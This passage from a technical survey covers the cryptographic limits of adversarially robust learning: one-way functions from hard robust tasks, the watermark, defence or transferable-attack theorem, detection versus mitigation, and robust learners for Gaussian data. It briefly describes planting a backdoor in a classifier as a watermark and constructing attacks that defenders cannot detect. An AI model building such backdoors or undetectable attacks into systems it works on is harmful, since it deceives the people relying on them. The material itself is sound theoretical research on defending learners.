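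The task with the random function g is hard without any assumption, because there are too few programs of limited length to approximate most functions. There are about a billion 30-bit inputs, and the chance that a given program agrees with g on at least 52% of them is below 2⁻¹²³⁹⁰⁰⁰. Only about 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰¹ programs are up to a million bits long, so almost certainly none of them reaches 52%. Seeing a million samples gives a learner the value of g on at most 0.1% of inputs.

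Both numbered conditions of Theorem 9.1 therefore hold for this task, and the proof uses only counting. Combined with this result, a version of the theorem that didn't require samplable data would prove that one-way functions exist, and hence that P ≠ NP. Proving such a version is therefore at least as hard as settling the main open question of cryptography.

In the task that uses the one-way permutation π, the sampler picks x first, so it never has to invert π, whereas a classifier would. Degwekar and colleagues compare this with the difference between problems that are hard on average and one-way functions. A problem is hard on average if an efficient algorithm can generate hard instances, but a one-way function requires an algorithm that generates them together with their solutions.

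### Hardness at every input length

Learning theorists want a learner that succeeds at all but finitely many input lengths. Goldberg and colleagues explain that if no such learner exists, each learner fails at infinitely many lengths but may succeed at others, so the function built from the task is only an infinitely-often one-way function.

The definition allows enormous gaps between hard lengths. If all even lengths were hard, a user could round down to the nearest one. But the function might be hard to invert only at lengths 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and so on, where each length is 2 to the power of the one before. Once computers became fast enough to break it at length 65,536, the next hard length would be a number with 19,729 digits. The hard lengths may also differ from one inverter to the next, so there may be no length at which all inverters fail.

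### Hardness for a typical task

Theorem 9.1 also assumes that the procedure Samp picks tasks that are hard on average. It is not enough for each learner to fail on some tasks in the family, because those tasks may be rare. If only one description in 2ⁿᐟ² gives a hard task, Samp almost never picks one, and perhaps no efficient procedure finds one. The function in the proof is then easy to invert on typical inputs.

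An auxiliary-input one-way function may still exist. It is a family of functions f_z, one for each public string z, with an efficient algorithm that computes f_z(x) from z and x. For every efficient inverter that receives z and f_z(x), and every inverse polynomial δ, there must be infinitely many z for which the inverter succeeds with probability below δ. The definition doesn't require that anyone be able to find such a z, and a z on which one inverter fails may be easy for another. A sender therefore cannot use the family to encrypt a message, because they wouldn't know which z to choose. The usual constructions of pseudorandom generators and functions from one-way functions still work for each z, so auxiliary-input one-way functions exist if and only if auxiliary-input pseudorandom generators and functions do.

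In robust classification, z can be the code that generates the task, and f_z can output an attacked sample P(x). An inverter for f_z receives z, so it gives a white-box learner, one that knows the code. Goldberg and colleagues show that white-box learning is easy if and only if auxiliary-input one-way functions do not exist. They credit one direction of this equivalence to Benny Applebaum, Boaz Barak and David Xiao (2008) and to later work by Xiao. "Easy" means that an efficient learner comes within any chosen ε of the best accuracy that any classifier, however slow, could reach.

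If no such functions exist, the learner can take a new x, draw many nearly random choices of the sampler's coins that lead to x, and take a majority vote over the resulting labels, much as Naor and Rothblum do. The proof fixes the random choices for these draws in advance and shows that with high probability the same choices work for nearly every x. There are 8n·log(1/δ)/ε⁴ of them, where δ is the chance of failure. That is about 37 million for n = 100, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, so the learner runs in polynomial time but is hardly practical.

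For the other direction, let G_z be an auxiliary-input pseudorandom generator that stretches n bits to 2n. The task is to predict the bit at a random position in its output from all the bits before it. A slow predictor is right with probability at least 1/2 + 1/(8n), which is about 50.1% for n = 128. A white-box learner whose accuracy came within 1/n² of this would do noticeably better than guessing. It could only guess on truly random strings, so it would distinguish them from G_z's output.

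Applying this result to the pairs (P(x), b) gives a version of the win-win theorem that doesn't average over tasks. It assumes that auxiliary-input one-way functions do not exist, and it covers every samplable task with a robust classifier that is right on 90% of neighbourhoods and every efficient attacker fixed in advance. For each such task and attacker, a learner given the code of both classifies nearly 90% of the attacked inputs correctly at every sufficiently large length.

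But the learner needs the sampler's program, and this excludes some tasks that are hard to learn from samples. Gourdeau and colleagues build such a task from any class of functions that is hard to learn in Valiant's model. Their sampler has to compute the label c(x), so a learner with its program has c and can get a robust classifier from it. The coding task based on learning parity with noise avoids this problem because its sampler needs only the public error-correcting code, so the sparse checks stay hidden even from someone who has read the whole program.

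Nobody knows how to get cryptography from worst-case hardness for learners that see only samples. An efficient learner in Valiant's model would break every pseudorandom function, but Goldberg and colleagues note that the converse is open. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) traces the difficulty to Valiant's definition, in which the function may be the worst in its class but the examples are random. The random examples make it difficult to prove that learning is hard from a worst-case assumption such as P ≠ NP, as Applebaum, Barak and Xiao showed formally. The 2025 paper derives lower bounds on a learner's running time from NP-hardness by also limiting the number of samples.

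For certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), cryptographers can derive average-case hardness from worst-case hardness. *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems* (2022) uses this to show that a common type of linear classifier is hard to learn from noisy labels. If a task's hardness comes from such a lattice problem, a worst-case assumption can be enough to show that a typical task is hard, which Theorem 9.1 requires.

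### Robustness that depends on a slow attacker

So far the learner has had too little computing power, but the attacker can be limited in the same way. A classifier may be safe only because the attacker lacks the time to find a damaging input, even though one exists. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) examines what such a classifier implies. The attacker in this paper receives a fresh labeled sample and can query the trained classifier and draw more samples.

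Let β be the probability that an attacker with unlimited time succeeds against the classifiers a learner produces, and let α be an upper bound on the success probability of every efficient attacker. Theorem 18 in the paper assumes that

- β exceeds α by at least an inverse polynomial,
- an efficient algorithm can sample the data, and
- an efficient algorithm can check whether two inputs are within the allowed distance.

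The proof also relies on the learner and its classifiers being efficient. The conclusion is that NP is hard on average in a strong sense. An efficient procedure can generate logical formulas, almost all of which have a satisfying assignment (a choice of true or false for each variable that makes the formula true), but every efficient algorithm has only a negligible chance of finding one.

The procedure trains a classifier h, draws a new sample x with label y, and writes a formula for the statement "x′ is within the allowed distance of x, and h(x′) is not y". A satisfying assignment contains a damaging input. If β = 0.5 and α = 0.1, half of the formulas are satisfiable, but an efficient algorithm solves at most 10% of them, since solving more would make it an attacker that succeeds more often than α allows.

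To widen the gap, the procedure combines 1,000 such formulas into one that can be satisfied only by solving at least 300 of them. About 500 of the 1,000 are satisfiable, and the probability that fewer than 300 are satisfiable is below 10⁻³⁴. An efficient algorithm solves at most 100 on average, so it solves 300 or more at most a third of the time. The procedure then requires solutions to many of these combined formulas at once, which makes an efficient algorithm's chance of success negligible.

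The attacker can be adaptive because the theorem concerns a single learner, which the procedure can run. But the conclusion is weaker than a one-way function, because the procedure generates a hard formula without producing its solution. Producing the solution would mean finding a damaging input, which no efficient algorithm can do. In the proof of Theorem 9.1, the function starts from the class b and the random coins, so the solution is available from the start.

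"Pessiland" is Russell Impagliazzo's name for a possible world in which NP is hard on average but one-way functions do not exist. Theorem 18 does not rule out this kind of robustness in Pessiland. Garg and colleagues leave open whether such robustness implies one-way functions.

The table lists what each condition contributes. The middle column assumes the other conditions of Theorem 9.1 hold, except in the last row, which concerns Theorem 18.

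| Condition | What follows with it | What is known without it |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed attacker defeats every efficient learner | A one-way function | With an adaptive attacker, a separate universal attacker for each time bound, and P ≠ NP if fast robust classifiers with short descriptions exist. Whether cryptography follows was open in 2019. |
| The data are samplable | The function in the proof is fast to compute | Hard tasks exist without any assumption, so they give no cryptography |
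| Learners fail at every large input length | An ordinary one-way function | An infinitely-often one-way function, if each learner fails at infinitely many lengths |
| A randomly chosen task is hard | A one-way function | An auxiliary-input one-way function, if each learner fails on some tasks even with their code. If learners see only samples, no cryptography is known to follow. |
| Efficient attackers succeed noticeably less often than unlimited ones | NP is hard on average. Whether one-way functions follow is open. | Limits on the attacker's computing power give no noticeable protection |

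## 2024 to 2026: a watermark, a defence or an attack that transfers

The min-max argument turns an adaptive attacker into a universal one, but the universal attacker may need to be larger than the classifiers it defeats. In *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024) extend the argument to prove that every learnable classification task has at least one of three things: a watermark that shows who trained a classifier, a defence against malicious queries, or a transferable attack, which fools every classifier of limited size.

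The attacker may submit any inputs, with no limit on how far they are from genuine samples. However, the inputs must look enough like genuine data that a defender of limited size cannot detect the attack.

### Three games between Alice and Bob

A task is now a random choice of a distribution D over inputs and a rule h that gives each input its true label. Both players can draw labelled samples. The players are circuits, which are programs for one fixed input length. A circuit's size is its number of logic gates, which corresponds roughly to running time. In every game Alice sends a batch of q queries and Bob responds. The letter ε now stands for an error rate, not a distance.

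| Game | Who supplies a classifier f with error at most ε | What else must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark | Alice | Every small Bob errs on more than 2ε of the queries and cannot tell them from genuine data. Some larger Bob errs on at most 2ε. |
| Defence | Bob | Bob raises no alarm on genuine data. If a small Alice makes f err on more than 7ε of her queries, he raises one. |
| Transferable attack | Nobody | Every Bob within the size limit errs on more than 2ε of the queries and cannot tell them from genuine data. |

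With ε = 1% and 1,000 queries, a small Bob must make more than 20 mistakes on a watermark or transferable attack, and a defence must catch any batch on which f makes more than 70 mistakes.

A watermark lets a company test whether somebody has copied its classifier, f. The company trains f with a backdoor, so that it errs on some secret inputs that look ordinary, and later sends those inputs to the suspect. A thief who has f but few resources of his own gets too many of them wrong. A competitor who used as many resources as the company to train a separate model can get them right, so the test does not accuse him of copying.

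In a transferable attack, Alice is a universal attacker because she never sees Bob's classifier. In the defence game, she is adaptive and receives the full description of f.

The formal theorem requires these properties to hold only with certain probabilities, some of them weak. The defence must leave a genuine batch unflagged with probability at least 13/24 (54%), and it may miss a damaging batch with probability up to 11/24 (46%). A Bob who ignored the queries and tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time on both kinds of batch. For a transferable attack, each Bob's error need only exceed 2ε with probability 1/8.

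### What the value of the game decides

The proof uses a single game. Alice offers a classifier f and a batch of queries, and Bob returns answers and, if he likes, an alarm. Half the time he receives a genuine batch in place of Alice's queries. His payoff is his probability of winning. He wins

- on Alice's queries, if he errs on at most 2ε of them or raises the alarm;
- on genuine queries, if he errs on at most 2ε of them and raises no alarm.

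He also wins whenever the error of f is above ε.

Both players choose among the finitely many circuits of size at most s, so by von Neumann's theorem the game has a value v, the payoff when both sides mix their strategies optimally. Bob can always get about 1/2 by copying the answers of f and tossing a coin for the alarm. The proof splits the remaining range of v at 19/24, about 0.79.

Suppose first that v is at least 19/24. Bob then has a defence. He learns a classifier f of his own, publishes it, and runs his optimal strategy on whatever batch arrives. He raises the alarm if the strategy does, or if its answers differ from those of f on more than 3ε of the queries. If f errs on more than 7ε of a batch and there is no alarm, the strategy's answers must be wrong on more than 4ε, so Alice would have won the game with that batch. If she could do this with probability above 11/24, Bob's payoff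 would be below

½ · 13/24 + ½ · 1 + 1/48 = 19/24

where the 1/48 covers the chance that the learner fails. This contradicts the assumption about v. (The calculation treats Bob's strategy as exactly optimal, although the proof uses a simplified mixture that is slightly worse.)

If v is below 19/24, Alice has a strategy that every Bob of size s handles badly. A Bob who answered both kinds of batch well more than 19/24 of the time, without using the alarm, would earn more than v. So would a Bob who copied the answers of f and told the two kinds of batch apart that often. What Alice has then depends on players of some larger size S:

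- If some Bob of size S answers her queries well with probability at least 21/24, she has a watermark.
- If no Bob of size S does, she can keep f to herself and send only the queries, as a transferable attack.

The argument applies to each input length separately, and different lengths may give different objects. The theorem therefore guarantees only that the same one of the three exists at a third of all lengths.

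### Why the watermark drops out

The theorem states that the transferable attack works against defenders of size S. The proof shows that these defenders make mistakes, but it shows only that circuits of size s fail to detect the queries, because the game includes no Bob larger than s.

If one considers only defenders of size s, a watermark is already a transferable attack, because a defender (Bob) who errs when given f also errs without it. Głuch, Goldwasser and Struss point this out in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025), which they rewrote in October 2026. (Grzegorz Głuch is the first author of both papers.) The paper also proves that every learnable classification task has either a transferable attack or a defence. Whichever exists has a size proportional to S and works against every opponent whose size grows more slowly than √S.

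They also calculate that, under their definitions, the constants of the three-way theorem allow a test to tell the attack's queries from genuine ones with an advantage of 0.58, or the defended classifier to err on 92% of an attacker's queries without Bob noticing. They lower these figures to 0.02 and 54% by changing the payoff to the probability of a correct answer plus the advantage in detecting Alice.

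Another choice of constants gives an attack on which every small defender errs 10% of the time and has a detection advantage of at most 0.01. The alternative is a defence that either errs on at most 25% of an attacker's queries or flags them at a rate that differs from the normal rate by at least 0.00005. Bob would need hundreds of millions of queries to notice a difference that small.

### Where the square comes from

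The players in the game have size s, but the winner has to carry out a mixed strategy, which takes a larger circuit. There are at most 2^(3s·log s) circuits of size s. Richard Lipton and Neal Young proved in 1994 that the number of circuits needed for a nearly optimal mixture is only about the logarithm of this total, times a constant that depends on the accuracy. A single circuit containing the whole mixture therefore has size roughly s²·log s. The proof sets s to about √S/log S so that this circuit fits into size S.

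Głuch and colleagues draw a rule of thumb from this. If an attacker has a computing budget of T, a defender with a budget of about T² can construct a defence whenever one exists. If a procedure with budget T² fails to find a defence, this is evidence that the task has a transferable attack.

The rule is stronger than the theorem supports. If no defence of size T² exists, one of size T³ still might. The theorem then guarantees only that an Alice of size T² has an attack (or a watermark) against every Bob of size T. The attacker in the rule has only size T, so she may be unable to run that attack. The failure of one procedure is also weak evidence, because the theorem covers all circuits of a given size, including those nobody has thought of.

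The theorem also does not show how to construct the watermark, defence or transferable attack. For s = 1,000 there may be around 2³⁰⁰⁰⁰ strategies to consider. Głuch and colleagues suggest that iterative methods for large games, with neural networks in place of circuits, might find good strategies without checking them all, but they report no experiments.

The constant is also large. At the accuracy used in the proof, a mixture for s = 1,000 needs about ten million circuits, or ten billion gates, which is 10,000 times s². On an ordinary computer, though, most of this is storage, because a program could pick one circuit at random and run only that one.

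Even without the constant, T² is a demanding requirement. A laptop that performs ten billion operations a second can complete 10¹⁵ operations in a little over a day. Squaring that number gives 10³⁰ operations, which would take a machine performing a billion billion operations a second about 32,000 years. Whether a classification task needs the square is an open question.

### Points near a hidden line

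To show that transferable attacks exist, Głuch and colleagues start with a simple task. The inputs are evenly spaced points on a circle. A hidden line through the centre divides the circle into two halves, and a point's label is the half it lies in. With K labelled samples, the best learner misplaces the line slightly and misclassifies about 1/(2K) of the circle on average.

An attacker who knows roughly where the line is could send only points close to it, since those are the hardest to classify. But a defender would notice at once that the points are bunched together.

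Fully homomorphic encryption hides the bunching. It lets anybody compute on encrypted data without decrypting it, and the result comes out encrypted too. In the full task, half of the samples are ordinary points with ordinary labels, and the other half are encrypted points with encrypted labels. A defender can learn the line from the ordinary samples and then run its classifier on an encrypted point, which produces an encrypted label. The attack is as follows:

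1. Collect on the order of 1/ε samples and estimate the line from the unencrypted ones.
2. For half of the queries, choose random points of the circle and leave them unencrypted.
3. For the other half, choose random points near the estimated line and encrypt them.

The unencrypted queries have exactly the right distribution, and no efficient test can distinguish an encrypted point near the line from any other encrypted point. Both kinds of sample are necessary. If every sample were encrypted, the attacker could still classify points but could not choose difficult ones, because it would not know where the line is.

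This example uses ε = 0.1% and ignores the constants in the proof. The attacker draws points from a zone that covers 4ε, or 0.4%, of the circle. A defender that has learned from 10,000 unencrypted samples, ten times 1/ε, misclassifies about 0.005% of the circle. All of these points lie in the zone and make up 1.25% of it. Half of the queries come from the zone, so the defender errs on about 0.6% of all queries, three times the threshold of 2ε. It would need about 31,000 samples, or 1/(32ε²), to get down to the threshold. This is why the attack can succeed with a budget of around 1/ε against defenders with a budget of around 1/ε².

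The formal budgets are 1,000/ε^1.3 for the attacker and 1/(100ε²) for the defender, so the attacker's budget is smaller only if ε is below about one in 14 million. A defender counts as "fooled" if it errs more than twice as often as the task allows. In the example above, a fooled defender still answers more than 99% of the queries correctly.

The example also falls outside the three-way theorem. The theorem is about classification, where each input has exactly one valid answer, but an encrypted query has many because many ciphertexts encrypt the same label. The example therefore doesn't show that the theorem's third option is necessary.

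The paper with the two-way theorem also contains a classification example that needs only ordinary public-key encryption. A genuine input consists of a public key, a bit y and an encryption of y, and its label is y. Alice attacks by replacing the visible y with a random bit, which changes at most one bit of a genuine sample. An efficient defender can neither decrypt the label nor notice the mismatch, so it errs on half of the queries, whatever its polynomial budget. Gluch and colleagues in effect reuse the giveaway bit from the 2018 and 2019 tasks.

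### From a transferable attack to an EFID pair

Głuch and colleagues also prove that a transferable attack always involves a form of cryptography. Let X0 be a batch of q genuine inputs and X1 a batch of the attack's queries. Suppose the attacker has size S_A, the attack works against defenders up to size S_B ≥ S_A, and a learner of size S_A finds, with probability p, a classifier with error at most ε. Then the distributions of X0 and X1 have the three properties of an EFID pair, with fixed sizes in place of "polynomial time".

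They are easy to sample, because a circuit of size S_A produces the queries. They are hard to distinguish, because this is part of the definition of the attack. It remains to show that they are statistically far apart, and for this the test may be as slow as it likes and may know the true labels:

1. Run the learner to get a classifier f.
2. Apply f to the batch and compare its answers with the true labels.
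3. Answer "genuine" if f errs on at most 2ε of the batch, and "attack" otherwise.

On genuine data f errs about ε of the time or less. The test is therefore right about a genuine batch with probability at least p − e^(−εq/3), where the last term is the chance of an unluckily difficult batch. On the attack's queries, the learner together with f is just another defender within the size limit, so it errs on more than 2ε with some guaranteed probability c. The statistical distance is then at least

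p + c − 1 − e^(−εq/3)

(The paper states half of this.) For the circle task, p and c are both 0.9 and q is 16/ε, which gives a distance of about 0.79. A defender cannot run the test, because the last step needs the true labels of the queries to count the errors, which are rare in one batch and common in the other.

An ordinary EFID pair would yield a one-way function, by the EFID lemma, and hence a pseudorandom generator. Głuch and colleagues warn that this may not follow here, because sampling either distribution requires access to the task, which supplies the genuine inputs and the attacker's training examples. Theorem 9.1 avoids this difficulty by assuming that an efficient algorithm generates the data. Under the same assumption, and with an attack that withstands every polynomial-size defender, one could probably add a training set to each batch, as in that theorem's proof. Fixed budgets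 such as 1/ε and 1/ε² leave a smaller margin, since the step from an EFID pair to a generator itself loses a polynomial factor.

Combining the result with the three-way theorem also does not prove that a defence, a watermark or cryptography must exist. That theorem guarantees only p = 47/48 and c = 1/8, so the two distributions may be only about 0.1 apart, and an efficient test may distinguish them with an advantage of up to 0.4. A fair coin and a coin that lands heads 70% of the time meet both conditions without any cryptography.

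The two-way theorem has better constants, but its attack needs a circuit of size S and is undetectable only to circuits smaller than √S, so a defender as large as the attacker might detect it.

### A defence when the class of rules is simple

For some tasks a defence exists against every attacker, even one with unlimited computing power. The relevant measure is the VC dimension of a class of functions, the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For example, the rules that label points on a circle by which side of a line through the centre they lie on have VC dimension 2, because they can label some pairs of points in all four ways but no three points in all eight.

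Głuch and colleagues build their defence on Rejectron, an algorithm that Shafi Goldwasser, Adam Kalai, Yael Kalai and Omar Montasser published in 2020. Bob learns a classifier f from the class and publishes it. When a batch of queries arrives, he looks for another function in the class that agrees with f on nearly all of his training data but disagrees with f on many of the queries. If he finds one, he rejects the queries where the two disagree and repeats the search.

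If f errs on many queries, the true rule is such a function, so the search must find one. On a genuine batch, no function in a class of low VC dimension is likely to behave so differently on the queries and on the training data. Bob raises the alarm if he has rejected more than ⅔ε of the batch. Otherwise, f errs on at most ½ε of the remaining queries, so its total error is less than 2ε.

The number of training samples is d·log²d/ε³ for VC dimension d, and the batch must be equally large. With d = 10 and ε = 1%, the training set and the batch each contain about 53 million samples.

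Bob's running time is a more serious problem than the number of samples. Głuch and colleagues assume that he can efficiently find the function in the class that best fits given data, but no efficient method is known for many classes. The public-key task shows why this assumption matters. If 3,000 random bits determine the keys, there are at most 2³⁰⁰⁰ possible rules, so the VC dimension is at most 3,000. A defence with a polynomial number of samples therefore exists, although the task has a transferable attack against every defender of polynomial size. The two results are compatible because finding the best-fitting function would amount to finding the secret key.

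### Detecting an attack or correcting the answers

So far Bob has defended himself by raising an alarm. He could also use the time after a query arrives to work out a better answer than his published classifier gives. Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, compare these two defences in a three-round protocol. The defender trains a model, the attacker sends inputs meant to fool it, and the defender either reports whether the inputs are malicious (detection) or returns corrected answers (mitigation). Neither defence may do much harm to performance on genuine data.

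For classification, being able to detect an attack is equivalent to being able to correct the answers. If Bob can compute correct answers to a malicious batch, he can detect the attack by comparing them with his published classifier's answers. Each input has only one correct label, so wherever the two answers differ, the published one is wrong. The other direction is trivial because the 2026 rewrite of the paper counts a detected attack as a success for either kind of defence.

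The comparison fails for generative tasks, where an input has many valid answers. Two good translations of a sentence may differ in every word, and the difference doesn't show that either is wrong. Gluch and Goldwasser construct a generative task in which mitigation succeeds and detection is impossible. It relies on three cryptographic tools:

- digital signatures that nobody can produce without the signing key;
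- short proofs that somebody knows certain data, which anyone can check and which reveal nothing about the data;
- identity-based fully homomorphic encryption, a variant with many separate decryption keys.

In the 2026 version's construction, every sample contains a fresh signature, so the number of signatures a party knows reflects how many samples it has seen. An input of level ℓ carries a proof that somebody knows ℓ different signatures, and a valid answer must prove knowledge of at least ℓ + √ℓ. Half of the inputs are encrypted, which hides their level. Only about one in a billion genuine inputs is above level 30.

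If Bob trains on a million samples, his published model cannot prove knowledge of more than a million signatures. The attacker gives the model an easy input, then keeps feeding each answer back in as the next input. Each valid answer raises the level ℓ by at least √ℓ, so the level would reach a million after about 2,000 rounds, and the model must fail somewhere along the way. The attacker encrypts the input on which it failed and sends the encrypted version. She needs the variant with many keys to check the model's answers to encrypted inputs, in case Bob has published a model that does better on those than on unencrypted ones.

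Bob can't see the level of the encrypted input, so he can't tell that it is unusual, but he can still answer it. He draws on the order of a thousand new samples, about the square root of the number he trained on, adds their signatures to the ones he kept from training, and computes a stronger proof under the encryption. This works as long as the attacker has not seen more samples than Bob has kept. No published model can do the same, because Bob has to finalize it before the attacker chooses her input, and she can always choose one that exceeds the model's limit.

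Using further cryptographic assumptions, Gluch and colleagues later built a similar task in which the level counts steps of a long computation that nobody can speed up much by working in parallel. Bob can answer an attacker's input correctly in only about the square root of his training time, without the trained model, so no transferable attack exists against defenders with that much time. A published model still fails, so the task also has no defence of the kind in the two-way theorem.

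In this example the opponents are somewhat larger than √S, but the two-way theorem requires them to be smaller. It is still an open question whether a generative task must have an attack or a defence once the gap is fully quadratic. The proof for classification does not extend to generative tasks, because it also relies on catching errors by comparing two answers.

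## 2025 to 2026: data on which robust learning costs little extra

The contrapositive of Theorem 9.1 guarantees a robust learner only if one-way functions do not exist, and only against an attacker fixed in advance. For some kinds of data, learning theorists have found robust learners without either restriction. These learners produce classifiers that give the same answer throughout the neighbourhood of most inputs, so even an adaptive attacker with unlimited computing power can't change the answer on those inputs. In *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026) prove the most general of these results. Their inputs are points in d-dimensional space whose coordinates are drawn independently from the standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

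### Boundary volume

The boundary volume of a classifier f is the chance that a random input lies within the allowed distance r of the boundary between the classes:

boundary volume = Pr[ some x′ within distance r of x has f(x′) ≠ f(x) ]

Distance here is Euclidean. This definition does not use the true labels, so a classifier that always outputs 0 has boundary volume 0, however often it is wrong. If f fails somewhere near x, then either f is wrong about x or its answer changes near x. The robust error is therefore at most the ordinary error plus the boundary volume.

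The simplest example is a halfspace, a classifier that labels an input by which side of a flat boundary it lies on. If the boundary passes through the centre of the Gaussian, the boundary volume is 8.0% at r = 0.1 and 0.8% at r = 0.01. Lange and colleagues say that a function has boundary profile K if its boundary volume is at most Kr at every distance r. For halfspaces, K = 0.8 is enough. A more intricate boundary passes close to more of the data, so it needs a larger K.

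Many papers use "robust learning" to mean learning from training data that somebody has corrupted, which is a different problem. *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) solves that problem for halfspaces. *Robust Learning of Multi-Index Models under Logconcave Distributions via Weak Partial Learners* (2026) treats functions of several halfspaces with maliciously changed labels. Neither guarantee covers changes to the trained classifier's inputs.

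### Why a robust target can produce a fragile classifier

The standard learner for Gaussian data is polynomial regression. It finds the degree-k polynomial p that minimises the average of |p(x) − y| over the training examples, where the label y is 0 or 1, then picks a threshold and outputs 1 wherever p exceeds that threshold. Adam Klivans, Ryan O'Donnell and Rocco Servedio showed in 2008 that this works well if the target has a small boundary, because a polynomial of fairly low degree then approximates it well. A 2026 refinement gives a running time of d^Õ(K²/ε²), where the tilde hides logarithmic factors.

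Polynomial regression gets within ε of opt_K, the lowest error that any function with boundary profile K achieves on the data. This guarantee, known as agnostic learning, doesn't require the labels to follow any simple rule.

So robust targets are comparatively easy to learn, but the learner outputs a thresholded polynomial, which may have a much larger boundary than the target. Lange and Vasilyan (2025), in *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals*, give the example of the sign of a product of coordinates. With 100 coordinates, the polynomial has degree 100, and an attacker only has to push the coordinate nearest to zero past zero to change the sign. On 55% of inputs, at least one coordinate lies within 0.01 of zero, so the boundary volume at r = 0.01 is 55%, compared with 0.8% for a halfspace.

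High accuracy doesn't prevent this. Suppose a classifier agrees with the target except in parallel strips that are 0.0002 wide and 0.02 apart. It is wrong on only 1% of inputs, but every input lies within 0.01 of a strip.

### Halfspaces first

Lange and Vasilyan solved the problem for halfspaces. Their result holds when the data follow a Gaussian or any other log-concave distribution (a broad class of single-peaked distributions) with the same scale in every direction and sufficiently thin tails. Their learner outputs a classifier whose error is within O(ε) of the best halfspace's and whose boundary volume is O(r + ε). It runs in time d^Õ(1/ε²), about the same as plain polynomial regression.

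The learner fits a polynomial while limiting how often random noise may change the answer. A corrector then makes many randomly perturbed copies of each input and flips the classifier's answer if too many of the copies get a different one. This removes small regions of the wrong class, such as the strips above.

The corrector can also remove islands that belong to the target. Lange and colleagues consider a target that is 1 only in a band between two parallel planes r/100 apart. Random noise almost always moves a point out of the band, so the corrector erases the band and leaves a constant function. At r = 0.5 the band holds about 0.2% of the data, so erasing it causes too much error if ε is 0.1%. Yet the target is simple, with K at most 1.6.

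### A learner for every simple boundary

The 2026 theorem covers every target with boundary profile K. For Gaussian inputs with arbitrary labels, the learner outputs a classifier with

error ≤ opt_K + ε and boundary volume ≤ O(Kr)

in time d^Õ(K²/ε² + K⁴r²/ε⁴).

The first term in the exponent comes from polynomial regression without robustness. The second term exceeds it only if Kr is larger than ε. For example, at K = 1 and ε = 0.1, both terms are 100 when r = 0.1, but the second is 2,500 when r = 0.5. So for small changes, robustness increases the exponent by at most logarithmic factors. Statistical query learners, which use only averages over the data, need time d^Ω(K²/ε²) for the same class even without a robustness requirement.

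Since a boundary volume above 1 is meaningless, r never has to exceed 1/K, and the exponent is at most Õ(K²/ε⁴). A gap of 1/ε² remains between this exponent and the one in the lower bound. The table shows the theorem applied to three classes from the paper.

| Target | K | Time if Kr ≤ ε | Time for any r | Lower bound for statistical queries, without robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balls | O(1) | d^Õ(1/ε²) | d^Õ(1/ε⁴) | d^Ω(1/ε²) |
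| Intersections of m halfspaces | O(√(log m)) | d^Õ(log m/ε²) | d^Õ(log m/ε⁴) | d^Ω(log m/log log m + 1/ε²) |
| Convex sets | O(d^(1/4)) | d^Õ(√d/ε²) | d^Õ(√d/ε⁴) | 2^Ω(√d + log d/ε²) |

Robustly learning convex sets takes time exponential in roughly √d. But ordinary agnostic learning of convex sets is about as slow for statistical query learners, so the difficulty does not come from robustness.

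For Gaussian data and fixed K and ε, the theorem also rules out the possibility that robust classifiers exist but are all slow, up to a loss of ε in accuracy and a constant factor in boundary volume. Any target with profile K has a robust approximation computable in polynomial time.

A second way to get robustness is to have the learner output a member of the target class, which is then as robust as the rest of the class. Lange and colleagues cite a 2026 algorithm of this kind by Sergei Tikhonov and Arsen Vasilyan for intersections and other combinations of m halfspaces. For intersections, the exponent of d is about log m · log(1/ε)/ε² for every r. However, the algorithm only comes close to the error of the best such combination, which may be higher than opt_K.

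### How an extra coordinate certifies robustness

Suppose the polynomial p takes values between 0 and 1 and the learner picks its threshold uniformly at random. The resulting classifier is wrong about an example (x, y) with probability |p(x) − y|. Its answer changes within distance r of x only if the threshold falls between the lowest and highest values of p there. If p ranges from 0.62 to 0.67 within that distance, the chance of this is 5%. So the learner only needs to find a polynomial that is accurate on average and whose range within distance r of an example is small on average.

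Computing the range of a polynomial on a ball is NP-hard in general. Limiting the polynomial's slope everywhere would keep the range small, but the polynomial must rise steeply at the boundary to be accurate.

Lange and colleagues add one coordinate, a, which stands roughly for distance from the boundary. They look for a polynomial Q(x, a) and use Q(x, 0) to classify. Q must rise at least as fast in a as it changes in any direction of x:

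‖∇ₓQ‖ ≤ ∂Q/∂a

If this holds everywhere, then for every x′ within distance r of x,

Q(x, −r) ≤ Q(x′, 0) ≤ Q(x, r)

This holds because, along the straight line from (x, r) to (x′, 0), the last coordinate falls by r while the others move by at most r in total. The fall in the last coordinate lowers Q at least as fast as the change in the others can raise it, so Q(x′, 0) is no higher than Q(x, r). The same argument starting from (x, −r) gives the lower bound. Two evaluations of Q therefore bound its values on the whole ball.

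For a halfspace, let x be the signed distance from the flat boundary and take Q(x, a) = Φ((x + a)/0.1), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This Q illustrates what the learner is trying to approximate, though it isn't a polynomial. With r = 0.1, the two bounds at x = 0.5 are both above 0.9999, so hardly any threshold makes that point fragile. At x = 0, the bounds are 0.16 and 0.84. The gap between the bounds, averaged over all inputs, is 7.9%, almost exactly the boundary volume of the halfspace.

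The training examples show which side of the boundary each point is on and say nothing about its distance. The learner searches among polynomials of degree k for the one with the smallest average |Q(x, 0) − y|, subject to the gradient condition and a limit of O(Kr) on the average gap. These constraints are convex, meaning that any average of two permitted polynomials is also permitted, and standard optimisation methods can handle them. (Lange and colleagues report that an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, proposed the extra coordinate.)

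They also have to show that a good Q exists. Starting from the target, they expand the region labelled 1 by a distance a, or shrink it if a is negative. The result jumps between 0 and 1, so they smooth it with random noise of size σ. Smoothing adds an error of about Kσ, which limits σ to about ε/K. Truncating the smoothed function at degree k slightly violates the gradient condition. The proof works only if the average squared violation is at most about exp(−r²/σ²), up to constants in the exponent, which requires k to be about 1/σ² + r²/σ⁴. Substituting σ = ε/K gives the two terms in the running time.

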